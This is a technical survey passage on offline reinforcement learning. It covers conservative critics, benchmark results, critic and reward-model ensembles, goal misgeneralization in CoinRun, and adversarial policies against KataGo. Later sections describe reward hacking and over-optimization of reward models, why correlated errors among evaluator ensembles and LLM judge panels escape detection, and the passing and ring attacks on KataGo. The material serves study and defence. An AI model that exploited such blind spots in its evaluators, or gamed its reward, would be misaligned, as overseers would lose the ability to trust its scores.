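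Unlike the other three designs, MOPO trains its critic on states that are not in the data, but its imagined runs are short. Jackson and colleagues report that MOPO gets its best results when these runs last 0.5% to 1% of a real episode's length, or 5 to 10 steps out of 1,000. MOReL, a related algorithm, ends an imagined run when its models disagree by more than a threshold, and COMBO combines MOPO's model with CQL's critic.

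### Benchmark results

Most comparisons use D4RL, a public collection of datasets from 2020. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The movement tasks use three simulated robots and several grades of data. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, "replay" data contain all the experience the medium agent collected during training, and "medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert. Other tasks involve a robot hand, a kitchen, and a four-legged robot that must reach a goal in a maze.

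CQL seemed like a large advance in 2020, but its results look less impressive now. In the medium-sized mazes it scored 61 and 54, while no method it was compared with scored above 8. Jackson and colleagues rewrote ten algorithms in one consistent code base and trained each five times on the movement datasets. The table shows each algorithm's average score over the three robots.

| Data | Cloning | TD3-BC | ReBRAC | CQL | IQL | MOPO |
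|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 8 | 22 |
| Replay | 29 | 58 | 72 | 79 | 67 | 56 |
| Medium | 54 | 65 | 84 | 53 | 66 | 67 |
| Medium-expert | 74 | 103 | 108 | 56 | 104 | 72 |
| Expert | 104 | 106 | 109 | 2 | 105 | 40 |

CQL and MOPO do best on random data, which contains little worth copying, and worst on expert data, even though an agent could do well there just by copying. CQL scored 3.3, 1.4 and 2.4 on expert data for the three robots, whereas the 2020 paper reported 104.8, 109.9 and 153.9 on datasets with the same names. Differences in code, settings or dataset versions might explain the gap, but a method is fragile if such differences can reduce its score from over 100 to nearly 0. Scores also varied widely between runs. MOPO averaged 46.6 on the hopping robot's medium data, with a standard deviation of 51.1.

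Jackson and colleagues see a deeper problem in how researchers choose settings. Many papers report scores after tuning an offline algorithm on the real task, with no limit on the number of trials. To account for these trials, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per algorithm, with settings drawn at random from the published ranges. They then simulated a developer who has 8 of these policies and a fixed number of test episodes. The developer picks the policy that looks best in those episodes, and the result is that policy's true average score.

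No algorithm did well on all nine datasets, which came from movement, maze, hand and kitchen tasks. ReBRAC was the best for at least one number of test episodes on five datasets, and IQL was on four. Outside the movement tasks, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked higher than sixth of ten and failed to beat plain behavior cloning. Their inventors had tested them only on movement tasks. The published versions were also given the true rule for when an episode ends, which may not be available in a real application.

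More testing sometimes led the simulated developer to choose a worse policy, an example of the optimizer's curse applied to whole policies. Some ReBRAC policies for the hopping robot had a lower average score than the best ones but a higher maximum. As the developer tried more policies, once each, the chance of seeing one of these policies have a lucky episode rose, and the true score of the chosen policy fell.

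A newer method tries to make the critic's targets more reliable. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the average of two critics minus half the difference between them as a lower bound, $Q_{LB}$. Before computing a target, the algorithm moves the policy's proposed action $\mu$ a short distance in the direction that raises this bound fastest:

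$$\mu_p = \mu + \sqrt{2\sigma}\;\frac{\nabla_a Q_{LB}(s,a)}{\lVert \nabla_a Q_{LB}(s,a)\rVert}\Bigg|_{a=\mu}.$$

The parameter $\sigma$ limits the distance and shrinks to zero during training. Adding the method to TD3-BC raised the total score on nine movement datasets from 677.5 to 703.3, and on six mazes from 163.8 to 425.6. On NeoRL-2, a benchmark with delays and other real-world complications, it scored highest on five of seven tasks, and the total rose by 3.8%. The paper's ranking of the older methods is not very reliable, because the scores for CQL and TD3-BC are identical on four of the nine movement datasets, which suggests a copying error, and CQL's scores in the larger mazes date from 2020.

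Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the critics' estimates were from actual returns. On medium data from the running robot, the average error was 133 for TD3-BC, 36 for CQL and 17 for the new method, while their scores were 48.3, 47.0 and 46.4 respectively. Removing 87% of TD3-BC's error did not improve its behaviour on this task. A cloning term can keep a policy close to the actions in the data even when its critic is badly wrong, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that an agent's success estimates are accurate.

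### When the values are too low

Too much conservatism can stop an agent from improving on its data. CQL's penalty depends on how an action's share in the policy compares with its share in the data, not on the number of records. Suppose a dataset has 98,000 records of a repair that works half the time and 2,000 of one that works 90% of the time. A penalty based on Hoeffding's inequality would be only 0.03 for the better repair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, CQL subtracts 0.49 from the better repair's value if the policy always chooses it. The policy with the highest value under CQL chooses the better repair 41% of the time and succeeds in 66% of cases, whereas always choosing it would succeed in 90%. Kumar and colleagues point out that a smaller $\alpha$ suffices as data accumulate, but choosing it well requires the kind of tuning that Jackson and colleagues criticize.

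The reductions also add up over a long task. In the example with repairs A and B, CQL lowered the policy's value by 0.056 in one state. If every later state has the same reduction and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 5.6.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lessen this build-up by following the recorded run for several steps before using the critic's estimate. Peng's Q($\lambda$) is an older rule that averages the targets for one step, two steps and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ each time. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the total reduction in the same example falls from 5.6 to 0.6. The values also move closer to those of the recorded behaviour, which itself keeps the policy near the data. Kim and Oh prove that their algorithm does at least as well as the recorded policy and comes close to the best one, and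 report consistently better results on D4RL than methods with one-step targets.

Values that are too low cause a different problem when the agent starts to learn from its own experience. Suppose it has learned a repair method that works 80% of the time, but CQL gives the method a value of 0.3. The agent then tries another method that works 50% of the time. Experience raises the second method's value to about 0.5, so the agent switches to it. The agent may return to the first method once experience has corrected its value too, but performance drops in the meantime.

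Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) diagnosed this drop in *Cal-QL* and proposed a small change to CQL. In the term that pushes values down, they replace $Q(s,a)$ by

$$\max\big\{Q(s,a),\ V^{\text{ref}}(s)\big\},$$

where $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, usually the recorded one, estimated from the returns that followed state $s$. Once an estimate falls below this floor, the penalty stops pushing. If the recorded agent succeeded 60% of the time from this state, the good method's value no longer sinks to 0.3 under the penalty, and a method that works half the time does not overtake it. Nakamoto and colleagues call such values calibrated, but they mean only that the values are at least as high as the reference policy's, which is a weaker demand than agreement between forecasts and frequencies. The floor also needs a run that passed through the state, so an unfamiliar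 state has none until the agent has been there.

### States that the agent first meets in use

Nearly all of these safeguards apply only at recorded states. TD3-BC computes its cloning term there, CQL lowers values there, and IQL trains its critic only there. In an unfamiliar state, BCQ's generative model still proposes actions, but the dataset has no actions from that state for them to resemble. Any remaining protection comes from how the networks happen to generalize, or from the few steps MOPO simulates with its learned model.

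How much this matters depends on what limits offline agents. Park and colleagues distinguished three possible causes: a poor critic, a poor way of turning the critic into a policy, and a policy that fails in new states. They used methods that train the critic before the policy, so they could vary the amount of data for each independently. The comparison covered eight environments and took 15,488 training runs.

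The way of extracting the policy often mattered more than the way of training the critic. On recordings of an exploring two-legged robot, AWR scored 99 with IQL's critic and 94 with a critic for the recorded behaviour. An actor that followed the critic's gradient, held back by a cloning term as in TD3-BC, scored 191 and 193 with the same two kinds of critic. It did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. Park and colleagues give several reasons:

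- AWR cannot move beyond the range of the recorded actions, even if the critic correctly rates a slightly stronger movement higher.
- A few records can dominate its training. A weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as a weight of $e^2$.
- Every weight is positive, so with little data a large network can end up copying all the recorded actions, good and bad.

The main exception was a large maze with a reward only at the goal, where the gradient-following actor scored 17 with IQL's critic and 0 with the critic for the recorded behaviour. Long tasks that end in plain success or failure are like this maze, so the critic may well be the bottleneck for a coding agent. Park and colleagues also tuned the extraction method separately for each amount of data, so their results show what each method can achieve with generous testing on the real task.

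Later results partly support the conclusion about extraction. Jackson and colleagues gave ReBRAC's cloning term the weights from AWR, while the actor still followed the critic's gradient. The combination beat ReBRAC at every number of test episodes on six of nine datasets and IQL on seven. Weighted copying therefore seems useful alongside the gradient, though a poor substitute for it. Replacing MOPO's actor-critic algorithm with ReBRAC also helped. The resulting method beat other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. These comparisons used final scores, so they don't show how much of the remaining loss comes from unfamiliar states.

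To measure that loss, Park and colleagues let IQL agents for six tasks continue to learn by acting. They tracked how far each agent's actions were from an expert's in the training states, in held-out recorded states and in the states the agent itself visited. As performance improved, only the last distance shrank in many tasks, while the other two often stayed flat. Agents can therefore improve a lot without getting better in recorded states. The flat distances don't prove that the agents were already optimal there, however, because an agent can differ from one expert and still act equally well.

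In two tasks, a simulated robot in a maze and a robot hand with a pen, Park and colleagues added noise to the expert that collected the data. The noise made the recorded actions worse but the states more varied, and agents trained on this broader data generally did better. Methods that keep a policy near its data work best when the recorded actions are good, which favors collecting data with less noise.

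To let the critic guide the policy in new states, as mentioned earlier, Park and colleagues froze it and adjusted each action as the agent was about to take it:

$$a \leftarrow a + \kappa\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small step size. This improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks they tried, sometimes by a wide margin. It also follows the critic uphill in states where no penalty has ever been applied, so a wrong slope there would lead the agent towards an overrated action. The gains reveal nothing about the level of the estimates. A critic that rated every action in a new state 0.3 too high would recommend exactly the same adjustments.

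## Ensembles of critics and what their disagreement shows

A single critic outputs a value for any state and action, but the agent cannot tell from that value alone whether any data support it. Training several critics to estimate the same values lets the agent also measure the spread of their estimates. It can do this even in a state it has never visited, where most of the safeguards described so far have no effect.

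The critics in an ensemble start from different random weights. Training moves their estimates towards the same values for recorded pairs of state and action, but their estimates for other pairs still depend partly on the starting weights. Suppose each critic estimates a value as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are features of the state and action. Every recorded pair has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a value of 0.5. Training brings $w_1$ to 0.5 in every critic but never changes $w_2$, which has no effect on the estimates for recorded pairs. For an untried pair with both features equal to 1, each critic's estimate is $0.5 + w_2$. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the estimates for this pair also have a standard deviation of 1.

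That spread would be 1 whether the true value of the untried pair was 0.5 or −5, because it comes from the starting weights. It shows that the pair is unfamiliar but doesn't measure how wrong the estimates are.

### How many critics the minimum needs

TD3 takes the lower of two critics' estimates to offset maximization bias. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, asked whether more critics could protect an offline agent with no other safeguard. They took SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm, raised the number of critics from 2 to $N$, and used the lowest estimate both in the targets and to train the policy. If the estimates vary normally around $m$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the lowest one averages approximately

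$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Taking the minimum therefore amounts to subtracting a multiple of the spread. The multiple is about 1.5 for 10 critics, 2.2 for 50 and 3.0 for 500, so doubling the penalty that 10 critics provide takes about 500.

With ten critics trained on data from the simulated running robot, the estimates for random actions varied more than those for the recorded policy's actions throughout training, so using the lowest estimate penalized random actions more. Over 18 movement datasets, the average score rose from 16.2 with two critics to 84.5 with enough critics, compared with 73.7 for CQL. Several of the hopping robot's datasets needed 200 to 500 critics.

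An and colleagues traced this to the critics' slopes. Critics that agree about a recorded action will disagree about a slightly different one only if their estimates change at different rates in that direction. If the estimates of all the critics rise by about 2 per unit of force, a push that is 0.1 stronger gains about 0.2 in every critic, and the minimum gains as much. An actor that looks for high values will find such a direction. An and colleagues therefore added a term to the critics' loss that penalizes similar slopes at recorded actions:

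$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets its strength and the cosine is 1 for two slopes in the same direction. The new algorithm, EDAC, needed fewer than 50 critics on the hopping robot and averaged 85.2 over all the datasets. It also trained faster than CQL. However, the extra term creates disagreement near recorded actions whether or not the critics are wrong there. The spread then works as a penalty, but it is no longer a measurement of what the data left open.

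### Shared and independent targets

An and colleagues trained all their critics towards the same pessimistic target, as many earlier algorithms did. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, prove that a shared target can make the final estimates optimistic. They compare these two ways of training critic $i$:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s', \pi(s')) \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = r + \gamma\,\big[\text{mean} - \text{spread}\big](s', \pi(s')).$$

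With independent targets, each critic bootstraps only from itself, and the agent subtracts the spread across critics at the end. With a shared target, the agent also subtracts a spread at every bootstrapping step.

The proof concerns very wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. Let $u$ list the spreads that arise in a single step, one for each next pair $(s', \pi(s'))$. Let the matrix $C$ describe how strongly the target for each recorded pair affects the estimate for each next pair. After many updates, the total penalty under a shared target is

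$$(1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \cdots)\,u.$$

The spreads in $u$ are never negative, but entries of $C$ can be, because training that raises one of a network's estimates may lower another. Suppose the next pairs A and B have one-step spreads of 0.1 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose also that lowering the target for the recorded step that leads to B by 1 raises the estimate for A by 0.5, and that there are no other effects. The penalty of 1 on B lowers that target by 0.9, which raises the estimate for A by 0.45. A's total penalty is then $0.1 - 0.45 = -0.35$, so the agent adds 0.35 to A's value instead of reducing it.

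With independent targets, the same effects act on each critic's own random deviations before the agent computes the spread. If the deviations at A and B are independent, A's penalty is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.46$. This penalty is a standard deviation, so it can never be negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues also simulated small random datasets with linear critics, and in 221 of 1,000 runs the shared target produced a bonus somewhere.

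Their algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets and trains the policy on the mean minus four or eight times the spread. The table compares it with published scores for CQL and IQL on the D4RL mazes, with two datasets per maze.

| Maze | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" data | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" data | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
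| Large, "play" data | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" data | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

These MSG results use the best of several settings for each dataset, so they have the tuning problem that Jackson and colleagues described. The comparison with shared targets is more convincing. Changing two lines of code to use a shared target made the algorithm fail completely in these mazes, with both 4 and 64 critics.

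On the movement tasks, a shared minimum over 4 critics did as well as MSG, but with 64 critics its scores dropped on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues got high scores on the same kinds of task with a shared minimum, using from a handful of critics to 500, depending on the dataset. A shared target can evidently work, but it is sensitive to the number of critics.

The critics' networks also have to be independent. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried ensembles that need less computation, including one whose critics share all but their last layer, and these failed in the mazes with most settings. Even with separate networks, MSG could need an added CQL-style penalty when the data came only from experts, because critics trained without examples of bad actions have little basis for predicting which untried actions are bad.

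### Penalizing a robot's plans

The spread can also guide an agent while it acts. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, gave a robot arm a learned model of its environment. Before each movement, a planner simulates many sequences of actions with this model and scores each by

$$\gamma^h\big[Q(s_h,a_h) - \lambda u_h\big] + \sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u_t\big],$$

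where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $h$ is the length of the plan, $u_t$ is the standard deviation of five critics' estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies wherever a plan leads, including states that are not in the data, and a developer can change $\lambda$ without retraining anything.

After training on 120 to 216 recorded runs per task, the robot reached a target in 72% of attempts, compared with 50% for the original planner. Twenty practice runs raised its success rate from 0% to 50% at picking up an object and from 11% to 78% at putting a pot in a sink. The original planner reached 28% and 61% on these two tasks, respectively. When unfamiliar objects surrounded the one to be picked up, practice raised success from 22% to 67%. When the object had a new colour, the robot never succeeded, before or after practice.

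The penalty does not explain all of the improvement, because Feng and colleagues also used IQL-style targets, more critics and a different mix of old and new data. In simulation, removing only the penalty reduced performance, though a very strong penalty sometimes hindered learning from practice. Another weakness is that only the critics form an ensemble. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan leads to a familiar state, the critics will agree about that state and the plan will receive little penalty.

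### Errors that all the critics share

Suppose ten critics estimate the value of an action, and each has an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, all ten critics overestimate the action about once in a thousand cases, and the minimum is 1.54 too low on average. Now let the correlation between any two errors be 0.9. Critic $j$'s error is then

$$e_j = \sqrt{0.9}\,c + \sqrt{0.1}\,u_j,$$

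where $c$ is common to all ten, $u_j$ belongs to critic $j$ alone, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.95 and the individual part one of 0.32. Only the individual parts make the critics disagree, so the minimum lowers the estimate by just $1.54 \times 0.32 \approx 0.49$ on average. The shared part moves all ten estimates together and leaves no trace in their disagreement. All ten are now too high in about 31% of cases.

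Choosing between actions makes this worse. If ten actions are equally good and their errors are independent of each other, the action with the highest minimum still looks about 1.0 better than it is. Averaging the critics hardly helps, because the average of $N$ critics with correlation $\rho$ is only as precise as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the ten critics here, that is 1.1.

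No method can recover an error that all the critics share from their estimates alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* by showing that adding any amount to an action's true value and subtracting it from every critic's error leaves the estimates unchanged. The same estimates are therefore consistent with different shared errors. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as the actual outcome, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

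*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses disagreement among critics that predict future safety costs to make a policy more cautious, but treats it only as a warning sign. The paper notes that disagreement can come from missing data or unstable training, and that critics that agree can still be wrong.

Disagreement among critics is evidence that a state is unfamiliar. Agreement makes large individual errors less likely, but it is only weak evidence that the estimates are correct, because it is equally compatible with a small shared error and a large one. The strength of that evidence depends on how much error the critics share in practice.

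### Reward models with the same pretraining

Reward models for language models are a good test case. A reward model is usually a language model fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of answers so that it can score new ones. Developers use the score to pick the best of $n$ answers or as the reward in further training. Both uses favor answers with high scores, and beyond some point, further optimization raises the score but lowers the real quality. This is called over-optimization.

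Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from the same pretrained model and the same data, with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and they flipped 25% of its preferences to imitate human disagreement. They then used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. When they ranked answers by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus half the variance, they saw no over-optimization. The larger model scored these answers up to about 75% higher than those chosen by a single reward model. Ranking by the plain mean did lead to over-optimization. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small penalty for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which hurt performance.

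Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and found less reason for confidence in ensembles. They pretrained the same architecture five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were about equally accurate on held-out preferences but often disagreed about which of several new answers was best. When one reward model picked an answer, models from the same pretraining run rated that answer higher than models from other runs did, so reward models that shared pretraining also shared overestimates.

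More varied ensembles did better. In one summarization test, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the starting model's. The selected summaries scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to select them, 87.3% with five models from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs.

Reward models from different pretraining runs still shared large errors. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data contained lists, but this rose to roughly 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and lost their numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so their disagreement gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's members disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but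 can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data. An and colleagues' critics with similar slopes had the same problem.

In contrast to the maze results, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three reward models sharing all but their last layer performed about as well as three separate ones. Perhaps reward models fine-tuned from the same base already make so many of the same errors that using separate networks adds little.

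### Panels of language models

Ensembles were still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty in early 2026, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Some methods state the underlying assumption explicitly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, assumes that the error in the reward is at most some function of the uncertainty. If uncertainty is measured by disagreement among the ensemble's members, an error they all share breaks that assumption.

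Combining models from different companies may help avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. But it also found that errors are more correlated between more accurate models, so better models may be less useful as checks on each other.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones by the formula above. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about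 94%.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is well above 72%, so agreement was informative. But nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. Ambiguous questions may explain some of the gap, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

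Models also fail together on questions of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended problems in mathematics, code and science, all 67 models it compared failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

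More cautious ways of combining scores have not solved this. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model, which was usually wrong, write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and used five reward models to choose among them. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Choosing by the minimum score, or by the mean with a penalty for disagreement, gave 10.8% in each case, a difference well within chance. More than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average.

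Afrin and Shihab also tried to use known correct answers to put an upper limit on the error of the combined score. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

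## Confident errors in Go and CoinRun

A critic can be accurate throughout training and still be badly wrong afterwards. This can happen when a feature always accompanies success in the training data without causing it. A critic that relies on this feature predicts every training outcome correctly, so training never corrects it, even if the agent collects its own data. When the feature later appears without success, the critic's estimates stay high, with nothing to indicate that they are unreliable.

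### A critic that values the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

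Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore gives a high estimate when the agent has run past the coin and reached the wall, even though the agent has missed its reward.

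A small example shows why training allows this. Let $c$ be 1 if the agent is next to the coin and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be 1 if it is next to the end wall. Consider critics of the form

$$V = 10\,\big[k\,c + (1-k)\,w\big].$$

In the training levels, $c$ and $w$ are always equal, so every value of $k$ fits the data perfectly. The critic assigns value to the coin when $k = 1$ and to the wall when $k = 0$. The agent's choice between them depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and a wall is much larger on the screen than a coin. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in training runs with different random seeds, which suggests that an ensemble of such critics would agree about the wall.

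The policy had learned to move right, even past the end wall that the critic had learned to value. In levels where the agent could walk through this wall, the critic typically gave its highest estimate just in front of it. An agent that followed the critic would have stopped there, but this agent walked through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy does not use the critic's estimates to choose actions, so correcting the critic after training would not have changed the agent's behaviour.

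When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often, and more such levels reduced the failures further. In the small example, if $c$ and $w$ differ in 2% of the states, the critic that values the wall is off by 10 in those states. Its mean squared error rises from 0 to 2, while the error of the critic that values the coin stays at 0. The CoinRun experiment measured the agents' behavior, but not whether their critics had improved.

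The counterexamples also have to differ enough from the usual training examples. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a region around the corner during training, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

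Rare counterexamples can have more effect if training uses them more often. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an adversary selects training levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice on those levels. In a similar maze, agents trained this way pursued the right goal even when only 1% of the available levels had the cheese away from the corner, while ordinary training failed at that share. But the developer still has to supply some such levels, which is hard when nobody has thought of the misleading feature.

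### The passing attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually with 19 lines each way. Players capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network has a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the probability of winning. Before each move, KataGo can search ahead through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

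Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These attackers play only legal moves and cannot see KataGo's weights, but they can query its network to predict its replies. Their first successful attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in succession. Under this rule, a pass by KataGo amounts to a claim that it has nothing left to do.

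The attacker secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo could capture these stones, but it passes instead. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Tromp-Taylor scoring rules give a player an empty region only if no opposing stones border it. The attacker gets its corner, KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones, and the attacker wins.

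This attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, whereas the attacker loses to amateurs.

Many Go players objected that the result depended on a technicality. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the paper, several commenters argued that KataGo had trained under rules closer to those humans use and was playing a different game from the one Wang and colleagues scored.

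That version of the objection is wrong. KataGo trained under many sets of rules and receives the current rules as an input to its network. The experiment used the rules most common in its training, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it pass early to suit human opponents. KataGo's training rules do remove some dead stones automatically, but only inside areas surrounded by stones that the opponent could never capture, even if their owner always passed. KataGo's areas in the published games did not meet this condition, so it would have lost under its training rules as well. One critic in the discussion checked the definition and withdrew the objection.

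Another commenter made a narrower and more persuasive objection, arguing that such positions are probably rare in self-play and that a network need not judge them correctly on its own if a little search can do so. Without search, KataGo picks its move from the policy head and never checks what will happen next. With search, it can examine what happens if its opponent passes too. That ends the game, so the search uses the actual score instead of an estimate. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack project's website, acknowledges that the attack stops working once KataGo uses even a small amount of search. At 8 visits per move, the attacker still won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% if it used its usual method of predicting KataGo's replies, which takes less compute.

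Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions whoever plays next loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up such positions, and it beat KataGo only when the rule was in force.

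### Certain of winning until the last moment

A new attacker trained against KataGo with the passing rule learned a different strategy, which also worked against KataGo without the rule. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it, which usually decides the game. A human player can easily see and avoid the danger.

For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before KataGo loses the ring. In some games it swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before settling. The attacker's estimates for the same games change more slowly and are less confident.

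Unlike the passing attack, this one still works when KataGo searches extensively. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the version with the passing rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with this much search is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 58% to 84%.

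More search made KataGo harder to beat and its judgement of decisive positions more accurate. But the value head also evaluates most positions inside the search. If it misjudges the ring in all of them, searching further ahead helps only when the search reaches the capture or positions close to it.

KataGo did not find and correct this error during training because it collects its data only from games against itself. A position enters the data only if both sides choose moves that lead there, and neither side is likely to attack a ring that both wrongly evaluate as safe.

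### Defences and new attackers

After learning of the attack, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network. Using a slightly different version of the same strategy, the updated attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000.

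Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second ran for nine rounds, each training KataGo against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The third used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

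New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
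| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones in a position where KataGo would then need to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so the attacker's seemingly dead group survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

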